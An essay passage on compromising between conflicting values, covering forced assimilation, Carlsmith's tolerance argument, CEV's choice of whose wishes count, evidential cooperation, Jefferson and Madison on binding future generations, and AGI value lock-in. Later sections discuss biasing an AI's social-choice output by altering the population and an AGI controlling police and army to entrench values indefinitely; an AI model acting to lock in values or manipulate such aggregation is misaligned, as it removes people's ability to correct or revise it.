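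Utah adopted this approach in 2020, when it reduced polygamy between consenting adults to a minor offence but kept severe penalties for cases involving force or fraud. Supporters argued that fear of prosecution had stopped people in polygamous communities from reporting abuse. The change made it easier for victims to ask for help, which Mill required before outsiders could step in.

### Forced assimilation

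Most of these arrangements try to prevent serious harm and keep members free to leave. Nobody asked Wisconsin and the Amish to adopt a view of education halfway between their own, and Rawls did not want Kazanistan and its neighbours to merge their ideas of justice. Groups that have to live beside each other can do so without wanting the same things, but they need rules about what each may do to its neighbours and its own members.

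Governments have often tried to replace the languages and beliefs of minorities with those of the majority. From the 1880s until the 1990s, Canada sent about 150,000 indigenous children to residential schools for this purpose, and churches ran the schools for most of that time. Teachers punished pupils for speaking their own languages, and many abused them. Thousands of children died. Australia and the United States also took indigenous children from their families. The governments of Australia and Canada apologised in 2008, and the American president did so in 2024. Article 8 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a right not to suffer forced assimilation.

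Officials believed that the residential schools would benefit the children and that later generations would be grateful. They were wrong about the gratitude, even though the schools had years to instill it. A defender of intervention can point to the 1829 British ban on widow-burning in Bengal as a case that turned out differently. Indian reformers such as Rammohun Roy had campaigned against the practice, and few Indians want it back. The ban stopped a particular kind of killing, had support from within, and left the rest of Hindu life alone, whereas the residential schools set out to change everything the children valued. The end of Mormon polygamy resembles both cases, because some wives wanted the practice to end but Congress pursued that goal by attacking the whole church.

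Groups sometimes combine their values by agreement. For more than a century, the Māori of New Zealand's Whanganui River disputed the government's control of it. They regard the river as an ancestor, whereas the law treated its bed and water as things to own and manage. After long negotiations, the Māori negotiators signed a settlement in 2014, and in 2017 parliament recognised the river as a legal person with two guardians, one chosen by the government and one by the Māori. The settlement writes part of the Māori view into national law and leaves existing private rights in place.

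## Should aliens with different values be treated by the same rules?

Few people today would defend forcing a peaceful minority such as the Amish to want what their neighbours want. Anyone who opposes this, but would forcibly merge a peaceful alien species' values with humanity's, needs a reason for treating the two cases differently. Belonging to another species is not a sufficient reason, just as belonging to another church is not a sufficient reason in the case of the Amish. One could also be consistent by holding that states should merge their minorities' values with the majority's, but the history of forced assimilation makes that hard to accept.

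The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), using an imaginary human sect. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, a machine in Yudkowsky's writings that wants as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone for their atoms. The sect's members also care mainly about paperclips, but they obey the law and treat people kindly. They spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens, or in warehouses if they are rich. Their neighbours collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television. Carlsmith thinks that a liberal society has no more right to stop the paperclip collecting than the stamp collecting. A neighbour who wants the sect to spend its money on something better has a meddling preference.

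Carlsmith would extend the same tolerance to a civilisation of peaceful aliens who spend everything they have on paperclips. He thinks a human who woke up among them with the power to take over should mostly leave them alone, even if they got little happiness from their work. He notes that the aliens in Yudkowsky's examples harm others, unlike aliens who merely waste their resources by human standards. When Yudkowsky tried to persuade an interviewer that the interviewer might want to take over an alien world, he described one with wars or something like factory farming, and the aliens in *Three Worlds Collide* eat children.

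Suppose the sect works harder than everyone else and, without breaking a law, eventually becomes more powerful than all other groups combined. Other people keep large, secure gardens, but most of the resources of distant galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would call this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs from an invasion because nobody owns the galaxies. He compares it to two countries racing to settle empty land. People who prefer joy to paperclips may join the race, but they may not attack the other side to win it.

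A consequentialist will find this too restrained when about twenty billion galaxies are at stake. Carlsmith acknowledges that even someone who normally forbids killing, but allows it when enough good depends on it, might allow it here. But the sect could make the same calculation and conclude that it should seize everyone's gardens. Someone who is certain that joy has value and paperclips have none can reply that only his calculation is correct. He would still dread anyone stronger who disagreed with him following the same rule. Carlsmith suggests that humans should try to be creatures that aliens would not fear if they were about to create us.

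### Do aliens differ in a way that matters?

Protecting victims is a good reason to intervene among aliens and humans alike. Parents are not allowed to torture their children at home, and most people think outsiders may sometimes cross a border to stop a genocide. Carlsmith points out that such intrusions usually prevent a worse intrusion on someone inside the home or country. The same rule would allow outsiders to protect Babyeater children, but not to interfere with paperclip makers who have no victims.

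Aliens might also disagree with humans far more deeply than any two human groups do. This counts against merging their values with ours, because the further apart two parties are, the more each loses by its own standards when they meet in the middle. If they stand 2 steps apart on some scale of values, each moves by 1, but if they stand 100 steps apart, each moves by 50. Outsiders are also more likely to misjudge what they are destroying. One reader of Carlsmith's essay complains that paperclips make alien values look empty by design, whereas people can often see the point of music they dislike. Deep disagreement is a better reason for staying apart, since two species with little in common may find it hard to share a planet.

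Aliens share no institutions with humanity, and on some theories this affects what each owes the other. *Artificial Persons* (2026) starts from Rawls's idea of society as a fair system of cooperation. Rawls thought citizens need two capacities, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what is good. The paper argues that a being could have both, in the sense that matters for politics, without feeling anything. If it had worked alongside people and helped produce what they share, excluding it from full standing would be hard to justify.

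On this view, a species that had traded with humans for a century might have a claim to a say in the rules of trade, while one that had just met them would not. But strangers have a claim against attack even without a history of cooperation. The North Sentinelese share no institutions with the people who land on their island, and hardly anyone thinks that this permits a landing party to remake them. Most of the arguments for binding dissenters also depend on shared institutions. A citizen who loses a vote had an equal say, and a tax evader uses roads that others pay for. Aliens who refuse a compromise have had no such say and received no such benefit.

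The remaining difference is power. Tolerance saves rivals of similar strength from destructive fights, and Carlsmith accepts that this practical benefit shrinks when one side can easily defeat the other. This may explain why a stronger species would break the rules, but it doesn't give it the right to. If anything, a stronger species may use less force, because it can protect others without resorting to more. A police officer who can carry a violent drunk outside has no excuse for shooting him, and the Superhappies could probably have protected every Babyeater child without altering any adults.

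Weakness is sometimes a better excuse, because frightened people may have no gentle way to protect themselves. But fearing what aliens might do someday is different from being attacked by them. Carlsmith notes that someone may kill five people who break into her house to murder her, if she has no other way to survive, but may not run over five people in the road to get to a hospital she needs. Aliens who are merely in the way are more like the people in the road.

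### Could the same principle protect humans from the Superhappies?

The human crew would stop the Babyeaters because children are suffering terribly, whatever their parents believe. A Superhappy can reason the same way about humans. Human children suffer pain and humiliation they never chose, and their parents defend this as part of being human. If humans may overrule the Babyeaters, it seems the Superhappies may overrule humans.

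A principle that separates the two cases cannot refer to either species. One candidate is that outsiders may use force to stop someone from gravely harming another who does not consent, but only as much force as the protection requires. Humans could then rescue Babyeater children, but not redesign the parents if they could keep the children safe in some other way. The principle also rules out most of what the Superhappies want from humanity, because an adult who feels embarrassed is not harming anybody else, and making humans eat infants protects no one.

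The principle permits part of the Superhappies' plan. Courts order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses over their parents' objections. If a safe treatment could end a child's agony, and her parents refused it because they believed suffering builds character, a court would probably overrule them too. The Superhappies therefore have a reasonable case for relieving severe pain in children. Their case for abolishing pain is much weaker, since pain warns people of injury and those born unable to feel it often hurt themselves badly. A treatment the child could reverse as an adult would also be easier to defend than a permanent change to the species.

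Humans who accept the principle must accept it even when it counts against them. Visitors who cared about pigs could use it to justify closing factory farms. A farmer could reply that pigs do not matter morally, but he would need a reason that the Babyeaters could not give about their young. He might say that Babyeater children, unlike pigs, can talk and plead for their lives. A Superhappy, who cares about pain, would ask why pain should matter only in animals that can talk.

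The principle also depends on an idea of harm that the parties dispute. The Babyeaters deny that eating a child wrongs it, and Carlsmith admits that liberal tolerance is not neutral and draws on particular human values. But outsiders can check their idea of harm against what the supposed victims do. Babyeater children run away from the adults. When the Superhappies come to rescue humanity from pain, many people kill themselves rather than accept the help. These reactions are evidence about who wants help, though they do not settle what is good for anyone.

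Some readers doubt that humans would act on any such principle. One commenter on the story expected the crew to condemn the Babyeaters and then do nothing, arguing that people act on little of the outrage they profess at foreign customs. Another replied that history is full of wars over religion and ideology. The first answered that those wars usually had economic or political motives.

Societies do sometimes act to stop what they abhor, though rarely when it requires a large sacrifice. After Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, its navy spent half a century intercepting slave ships off West Africa and freed about 150,000 people, at great expense. But in April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. The commenter's objection is a reason to find the story less realistic, but it doesn't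 show what the crew ought to do. It does suggest testing the crew's motives by asking whether they would still want to intervene if the Babyeaters could fight back.

### Whose values count?

A limit on force can protect beings who have no part in making decisions. A procedure that combines values has to settle which beings do have a part. CEV, Yudkowsky's plan for extrapolating people's wishes, counts every living human equally and nobody else. Arbital defends the boundary group by group:

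| Group | Does CEV count their wishes? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontacted tribes, young children, frozen patients whom doctors might revive | Yes | It would be inconsiderate to ignore living people because they are powerless; they will live in the resulting future; their relatives might object |
| Other mammals | No | Including them might be a mistake; their extrapolated wishes might be horrifying; they neither support the project nor threaten to oppose it |
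| The dead | No | The living can choose to honour their wishes; the dead cannot complain |
| Intelligent beings elsewhere | No | Their wishes might be utterly alien; humans can choose to include them later; they are not here to withdraw their support |

Arbital's example of an alien mind is an intelligent descendant of the ichneumonid wasps, many species of which lay their eggs inside living caterpillars. This descendant might want to lay its eggs inside everybody. Arbital argues that if humans ought to care about such creatures anyway, humanity's extrapolated wishes will include that concern, and the machine will act on it.

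Arbital recognises that the builders could use this argument to justify extrapolating only their own wishes, since if they ought to care about the rest of humanity, their better-informed selves will. It says they should count all humans because other people can help the project, tolerate it or fight it. But an uncontacted tribe can do none of these things. Arbital includes the tribe because its members are powerless and will have to live with the result, which is also true of cows.

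None of these reasons alone justifies drawing the boundary exactly around living humans. The best argument for that boundary is that it is simple and most people now alive might agree to it. That would make it a sensible treaty among humans, but it gives an alien or an animal no reason to accept being left out.

Carlsmith thinks the boundary should move if humans come to share the world with others. He imagines programmers deciding whom CEV should include when there are already many AI systems that are as intelligent as people, matter morally and have very different values. Excluding them for not being human would be prejudice, and excluding them for their values would also justify excluding many humans, and eventually everyone except the programmers. Aliens who had settled on Earth would have the same claim to be included. Carlsmith would not let sadists or slave-owners do as they liked,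 whatever their species. The wasp's descendant is a real danger, but Cederborg's human fanatics, who want to torture heretics, pose a similar one.

Like Cederborg, Seth Baum (2020) denies that society has a single view for a machine to find. The machine's designers must first decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). They cannot leave standing to a vote, because they would first have to decide who votes. Suppose three humans want to exclude four aliens, who all want to be included. The aliens lose by three to none if only the humans vote, but win by four to three if everyone does.

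Standing, or whose values count, would almost settle the Babyeaters' case by itself. If everyone who can talk has an equal vote, the young could easily outvote their parents, who may have a hundred children each. If only adults vote, the eating continues, which also keeps the adults in the majority. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a later paper by Baum, warns that someone could similarly change a machine's answer by changing the society whose values it combines. They could do this through fertility policy or even genocide, which would remove the victims' votes if only the living were counted.

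Adrià Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that every being that can feel should have standing. A superintelligent machine could make life better or worse for animals and for any digital minds that people create, so he proposes that it extrapolate their volitions as well as ours. He calls this Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Moret answers fears about what such beings might want by saying that the machine would follow what they would want after reflection, not what they want now.

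This reply works better for aliens than for hens. An alien that can argue already has opinions and some way of revising them, so its extrapolated self would have something to build on. To reflect, a hen would need so many new abilities that whoever supplied them might determine its conclusions. But people can protect a hen without asking what it would conclude if it could reflect. It avoids pain and suffers in a cage too small to turn around in, and those interests can count in the decision much as a baby's do when a guardian acts for it. Moret is right that whether a machine treats animals' suffering as important should not depend on whether humans care about it, but that doesn't mean every animal needs a vote.

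### Civilisations that nobody can contact

Some civilisations may be so far away that no signal could ever pass between them and us, so we could neither ask for their consent nor conquer them. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that we may still have a reason to take their values into account.

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and cannot communicate. Anyone who replies "C" gives each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5 for himself. Choosing D makes a player $5 richer whatever the others do. But if all twenty choose D they get $5 each, and if all choose C they get 19 × $2 = $38 each. The players also know from the letter that they think alike about such problems. A player who chooses C therefore has evidence that the others are choosing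 C too, so he recommends choosing C. Many decision theorists disagree, because one player's choice does not cause anyone else's.

If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilisations that reason as we do but want different things. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or do something worth 100 to distant beings who care about art and science. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art may face the opposite choice in a world already full of it. If the two think alike, her generosity is evidence that the other person will be generous too. Cooperating on this basis is called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

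How much evidence she has depends on how closely their decisions match. Let *b* be what she gains if the other cooperates, and *c* what it costs her to cooperate. Write P(C|C) for the probability that the other cooperates if she does, and P(C|D) for the probability that the other cooperates if she does not. She should cooperate if

*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

If their choices match 80 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the gain has to be more than 5/3 of what she gives up. The gain she needs grows without limit as the match rate falls towards 50 per cent. Critics doubt that humans resemble distant aliens closely enough for the argument to matter.

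The beneficiary need not be able to return the favour. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a civilisation discovers a primitive neighbour that it could easily destroy for its resources. If it spares the neighbour, it gains evidence that stronger civilisations will spare weaker ones, including itself. This gives a powerful civilisation a selfish reason for restraint, unless it knows that it is the most powerful and did not commit itself before finding out. The argument does not make anyone moral. Oesterheld observes that twenty sadists who played the game for hours of torture would produce more torture by cooperating.

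Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice of a compromise as a bargain between parties who cannot talk to each other or enforce an agreement. In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob, in a different place, has 5. Each cares about what happens in both places. Alice gets 1 unit of utility for every unit spent on her aims. Bob has diminishing returns, and gets √(2*r*) from *r* units spent on his aims in one place. If each spends everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

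Now suppose that Alice spends 2 of her units on Bob's aims and Bob spends 3 of his on hers. Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11. Bob gets √4 from the 2 units Alice spends on his aims and √4 from the 2 he has left, for a total of 4. Both gain, although neither has sent the other anything.

Many other divisions would also benefit both, so they need a way to settle on the same one without talking. Treutlein proves that they can get everything possible from cooperating only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, as Oesterheld had argued. He warns against setting the weights just by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, since that can leave someone worse off than without a compromise. He suggests that Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains, might be an obvious choice for agents who reason alike, though it still requires a baseline for measuring those gains. Treutlein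 thinks coercion should not matter here because nobody makes explicit threats, but he leaves open whether imagined threats could influence the bargain, as they do in ordinary bargaining.

Alice has not imposed anything on Bob, though he has not consented to any of this and may never have thought about her. He keeps his 5 units and his own values, and if he rejects her reasoning he can spend everything on himself. She has only given his values some weight in deciding how to use her own resources, as someone might plant a tree that a dead friend would have liked. If she is wrong about what he wants, she wastes her resources but takes nothing from him. Such mistakes are likely, since nobody has observed an alien's values. *Implications of ECL*, a speculative draft, says it would be surprising if the theory told people to give random aliens' values more than half the weight of their own.

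Other people may still have grounds to complain. Treutlein notes that when two parties cooperate, a third can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. And if Alice is a government, the 2 units she spends on Bob's aims belong partly to her citizens. If a person concludes that distant Babyeaters would be pleased to learn that humans had adopted a version of their central practice, she may give their wish some weight in her own life, so long as she harms nobody. But if she makes her neighbours take part, she is imposing a compromise on them, and the aliens' absence doesn't excuse that.

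## May a compromise bind people who do not exist yet?

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that it does not. He thought nobody had raised the question before. He was then the American minister in Paris, where the French were drafting a constitution.

Jefferson started from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and keep what it produces but may not use it up. A society's laws can make an heir pay a dead man's debts. But no society stands above two successive generations to make such a law for them, so Jefferson thought they were related in the way two independent nations are. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa to eat, drink and be merry, on condition that after 19 years the French would pay 12.5 per cent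 interest for ever. He thought their descendants would owe nothing.

Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". He calculated the figure from a table of deaths. If people are born and die at the rates it gives, half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead 18 years and 8 months later. He reasoned that because a nation decides by majority, its decision lapses once most of the adults who were alive when it was made are dead.

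Under Jefferson's rule that laws expire after 19 years, a law still binds many people who had no say in it. In his imaginary society there are 348,417 adults, and 10,675 people turn 21 each year. After one year, about 3 per cent of the adults were too young to take part in the decision. By the time the law expires they make up half, so the rule only keeps them from outnumbering those who did take part.

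Jefferson also considered the reply that later people are free because they can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that repeal is much harder than it sounds, because representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them. A law that expires on its own avoids these obstacles.

### Madison on what the dead leave behind

James Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), welcomed the idea of laws that expire unless renewed as a curb on unjust burdens, but doubted that it would work. He thought a constitution that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age brings, and the country might find itself with no government. Most property rights would lapse too, because they depend on ordinary laws. Land would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over whether to restore the old rules. Good laws would also be hard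 to renew, because renewal would face the same obstacles as repeal.

Madison also argued that the living inherit the improvements the dead made to the earth and owe something in return. A debt that paid for repelling an invader also benefits people not yet born, so it is fair for them to pay part of it, as long as they pay no more than the benefit was worth. Wurman, in *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, extends this reasoning to the American constitution, treating it as an improvement that leaves its beneficiaries indebted to the people who made it.

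The argument works well for money, because people can compare a debt with what it paid for. It is harder to apply to a compromise between values, because later generations may deny that the compromise benefited them. If a treaty ended a religious war by establishing a single mixed church, almost everyone born later would be glad of the peace, but many might reject the church.

Madison ultimately fell back on tacit assent, and he thought Jefferson had to as well. Majority rule itself requires people's agreement, and someone who has just turned 21 has never given it. Without tacit assent, a society would need everyone's express agreement again each time new members came of age. This is a good objection to Jefferson, who would let a law bind that newcomer for years, but it does not show that the newcomer has really assented. Hume's poor peasant cannot afford to leave, and being born after the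 constitution was adopted does not make him any freer to do so.

A constitution that is hard to amend makes the problem worse. The founders let the American constitution take effect once nine of the thirteen states, or 69 per cent, had ratified it. To amend it, their successors normally need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Today, thirteen states with less than 5 per cent of the population could block an amendment. The founders also forbade, until 1808, any amendment against the import of slaves. They gave themselves more freedom than they left to later generations, which is difficult to defend unless their judgment was better.

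New York State takes a middle way by asking voters every twenty years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, which stays in force if they say no. Voters refused by a large margin in 2017. The arrangement avoids the gap in government that Madison feared, and it gives the constitution the actual consent of most of those who voted.

### People who owe their existence to the settlement

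In the earlier valley example, farmers, traders and herders could live apart, with each group's well-being at 6, or adopt a single law that left the herders at 3. Suppose they adopt the law, and a herder called Mara is born 150 years later. Her life is hard but worth living, and she complains that her ancestors' bargain made her worse off.

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this complaint may be false. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A law that moves people into market towns changes who meets whom and when they have children. After 150 years, probably nobody in the valley would have existed without the law. If the groups had stayed apart, other herders would have lived at 6, but Mara would not have been one of them. She cannot say that the law made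 her life worse than it would have been, since she would not have existed without it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Defenders of the law can try to answer her other complaint, that she never agreed to it. If she is glad to be alive, and would not have existed without the law, perhaps she should accept the law too. Parfit considered a similar argument about rights, that people who owe their lives to a reckless policy might waive their objection to it once they knew the facts.

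A person can be glad of an act's consequences and still reject the act. In 1982 Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who take a rich man's money to conceive a child and hand it over to him as a slave. The child would not have existed without the contract and may find life worth living, yet few people would say the contract binds the child. James Woodward argued in 1986 that a person can be wronged without ending up worse off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still violated his rights. Shiffrin's story of the gold cubes supports the same conclusion.

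Parfit's own response was that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than those who would have lived instead. On this view, the founders of the valley's law had a reason to choose differently, though no particular person could complain of their choice. This gives a reason to care how good a settlement will be for whoever lives under it, but it does not explain why those people should also have a say.

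Mara's complaint about consent is much stronger if she directs it at the people who enforce the law now. When officials stop her from grazing her sheep, their decision has no effect on whether she was born. She can compare her life if they keep enforcing the law with her life if they stop, and the second may be better. The non-identity problem is, at most, a defense of the founders' original decision. It does not excuse living people for continuing to enforce the law. Jefferson meant something close to this when he called an expired law an act of force.

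If the founders had made the law enforce itself, with no official who could decide to stop, Mara would have no one alive to complain to. Her remaining objection would be that the founders chose to leave no one who could listen, when they could have made the same law and left someone who could.

### Choosing what successors will want

Founders can also influence whether their descendants want to complain. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to a form of this, parents choosing their children's genetic traits. He thought people must be able to see themselves as authors of their own lives, and that someone whose parents designed her would find another person's intentions in her body. A review of the book in Times Higher Education quotes his charge that the designer changes another person's starting point "in an asymmetrical and irrevocable way".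 Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents may presume that the child would agree to it.

The obvious reply is that parents already shape their children without consent, by passing on a language, a view of the world and much of a child's character. Habermas answered that people can later revise or reject their upbringing. Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature* finds his arguments on this point confused, and notes that genes do not work like a program, because they affect a person only in combination with all the other influences on that person. *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship* (McConnell, 2010) argues that the objections of Habermas and others to fixing children's futures fail, but tries to explain why they appeal to so many people.

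The critics are right that genes are not special in this way. A girl whose parents gave her genes for musical talent can still become a plumber, while a boy who learned very young that doubters go to hell may never manage to doubt. But Habermas's two adjectives describe something worth worrying about, whatever method parents use. Upbringing is usually less one-sided than genetic design because children argue. A fourteen-year-old can question the religion her parents teach, and parents sometimes change their minds. *Genetic enhancement as care or as domination?* (2005) starts from the fact that children's dependence makes all upbringing unequal, and asks parents to moderate their expectations and respect how their children differ from them.

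The non-identity problem complicates Habermas's objection. If parents edit an embryo's genes, the child can say that she would otherwise have grown up without the change. If they pick one embryo out of ten, the child may still resent their plans for her, but she cannot say that she would otherwise have lived an undesigned life, because another child would have been born in her place.

A generation with enough control over its successors could make all of them approve of its compromise. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that a future dictatorship might not need secret police, because it could create a population that sincerely endorsed it. Many of those citizens might be artificial minds, whose makers could choose their preferences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that people could design such minds to enjoy servitude and never complain, and that this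 might still be bad.

Approval produced by an intervention cannot justify that intervention. The usual explanation is that the intervention replaced values the being already had, as when the Superhappies alter a Babyeater. This does not quite fit a being created with designed values, because it had no earlier wishes to override. Its values are its own in much the same way that anyone's are.

The successors' approval cannot show that the designers chose well. If the designers could have made their successors approve of any settlement, the successors would have been certain to approve whether it was good or terrible. By contrast, the departures that Justice Douglas cited in the Amish school case were informative because the young people who stayed could have left.

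The successors' values still matter once they exist. A reformer who regretted the design could correct it only by altering people who did not want him to, and he would have no better claim to do this than the Superhappies have to alter the Babyeaters. If a generation makes its successors approve of the design, later people may therefore be unable to undo it without imposing on someone themselves.

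It also loses a way to discover its mistakes. Forethought cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and others with better ideas replace them. If morality advances the same way, its progress depends on new people growing up without too much pressure to agree with their elders.

### What should the ancient Greeks have done?

People who favour CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for a machine that acts on humanity's better-informed wishes, ask what the ancient Greeks could have done if they had been able to build a machine that would control the future, without ruining things for everyone who came later. Arbital suggests that if the Greeks had given the machine their own values, it would have spent the following millennia arranging glorious deaths in battle.

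A modern list of good things, such as liberal democratic values, might look just as narrow in a million years. Letting the machine's values drift at random would be no better, since not every change is an improvement. If the Greeks had asked it to predict what people would believe in a thousand years and act on that, the machine would have influenced those beliefs. Without its influence, people might have accidentally altered their own brains and ended up in mindless bliss. Arbital answers that the Greeks should have specified which kinds of change count as progress, as CEV does.

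This would probably have helped correct some Greek errors. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people cannot deliberate for themselves, and a machine that knew more about human minds would have rejected the claim. CEV would also have counted the wishes of the slaves. It is less clear that knowledge would have ended the love of glory in battle, since a warrior may have all the facts about war and still admire a heroic death. The machine would have preserved any Greek values that did not rest on mistakes, and later people would have lived under them.

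The result might have shocked the Greeks into rejecting it. But if they had put it into effect without examining it first, they might not have noticed a flaw in the design until the machine had destroyed their world.

CEV does not count future people, animals, aliens or the dead. One of Arbital's reasons for counting powerless groups such as small children is that they will live in the future that the machine shapes. This reason applies even more strongly to people born later. The reader who disputes Arbital's equal weights also imagines a woman with many children who wants future generations to be given weight.

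Giving them votes would be hard, though, because the machine's choice determines who will exist. Suppose one plan would create 10 billion people and another 20 billion, and all of them would like the plan that created them. If everyone who would exist under either plan had a vote, the second plan would win by two to one because it creates more supporters. Whoever designed the plans could win any vote by having their preferred plan create enough people who would like it.

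There is a good reason to deny future people a vote, but it does not justify ignoring their interests. Arbital says that the machine should take into account whether our descendants would predictably want something different, and it relies on the extrapolated wishes of living people to ensure that the machine does so. Future people would then depend on the goodwill of the living, as they already do.

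There are ways to strengthen people's goodwill towards future generations. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living there in 2060, and they favoured more ambitious ideas than the groups that spoke for the present. They could only guess what future residents would want, but they had the job of arguing for them.

### Locking values in

The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines value lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be changed. The philosopher William MacAskill made it a central concern of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He has since come to think that lock-in does not require change to be impossible, since rulers who could change their values might never do so.

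Older regimes could not preserve their values indefinitely, because rulers died, their heirs had different ideas, and outsiders conquered them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work of people, would make this feasible. Such machines could preserve detailed values exactly and run institutions that pursued them for millions or even trillions of years. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could train a machine to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, store copies in several places, and check its successors against the original. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever people disputed what the American constitution meant.

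Lock-in could also come gradually. A government sure of only ten years in power might use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last that long.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. He thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that could produce permanent values, in which a single machine rapidly outgrows all its rivals, and he doubts that this will happen. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years, so its values might not last for ever. This is a fair objection to calling the values permanent, but people born before then would still have to live under them.

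In a passage that appears in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill says that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, open-minded values are better than narrow ones, but that removing the risk of lock-in is better still. The article criticizes him for paying too little attention to conscience. Even a settlement that its makers consider open-minded can require something that a later person's conscience forbids, so that person needs a way to refuse or change it.

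### Terms that later people can change

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes Jefferson's letter and proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. If machines come to do most of the thinking, the period could instead end after a certain amount of computation. The proposal seems best suited to questions that nobody yet understands well, such as what rights artificial minds should have and who may use the resources of space.

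Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. The countries that founded Intelsat, a joint project to build the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and those took effect four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because they knew the first terms would not last.

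People who can change the terms of a compromise can also take back what it promised. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists and the welfarists each value a settlement at 60 and a fight at 50. Suppose the welfarists expect to be so weak in thirty years that they would get nothing if anyone reopened the terms. If the chance of reopening is *p*, and we count only the long-run result, the settlement is worth 60(1 − *p*) to them. They would accept it at 10 per cent, when it is worth 54, but at 20 per cent it is worth 48 and they would rather fight now, while they still have an even chance. They will refuse any settlement that is more than one-sixth likely to be reopened.

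Some agreements also become impossible if people wait. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares them to insurance, which a homeowner can buy before lightning strikes her house but not afterwards. Two people who disagree about ethics could similarly agree to give more influence to whichever of them turns out to be right. finm's claim that such deals benefit all the parties and hurt nobody else is doubtful when a deal divides up resources that later generations would have used, since they are not parties to it. His proposed cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake would help to protect them. In a comment, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people to apply them later. This would reassure a party that trusts its successors, but not one that expects its rivals to apply the principles.

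Revision is fairest when both sides can take back what they gave. In 1820 the US Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free state, and banned slavery in most of the remaining western territory north of a fixed line. In 1854 a later Congress repealed the ban. Missouri remained a slave state, so opponents of slavery lost most of what they had gained while its supporters kept their gains, and settlers were soon killing each other in Kansas. Permanent terms would have kept slavery out of Kansas, but they would also have kept it legal in Missouri to enslave people who were not yet born and whose parents had no vote.
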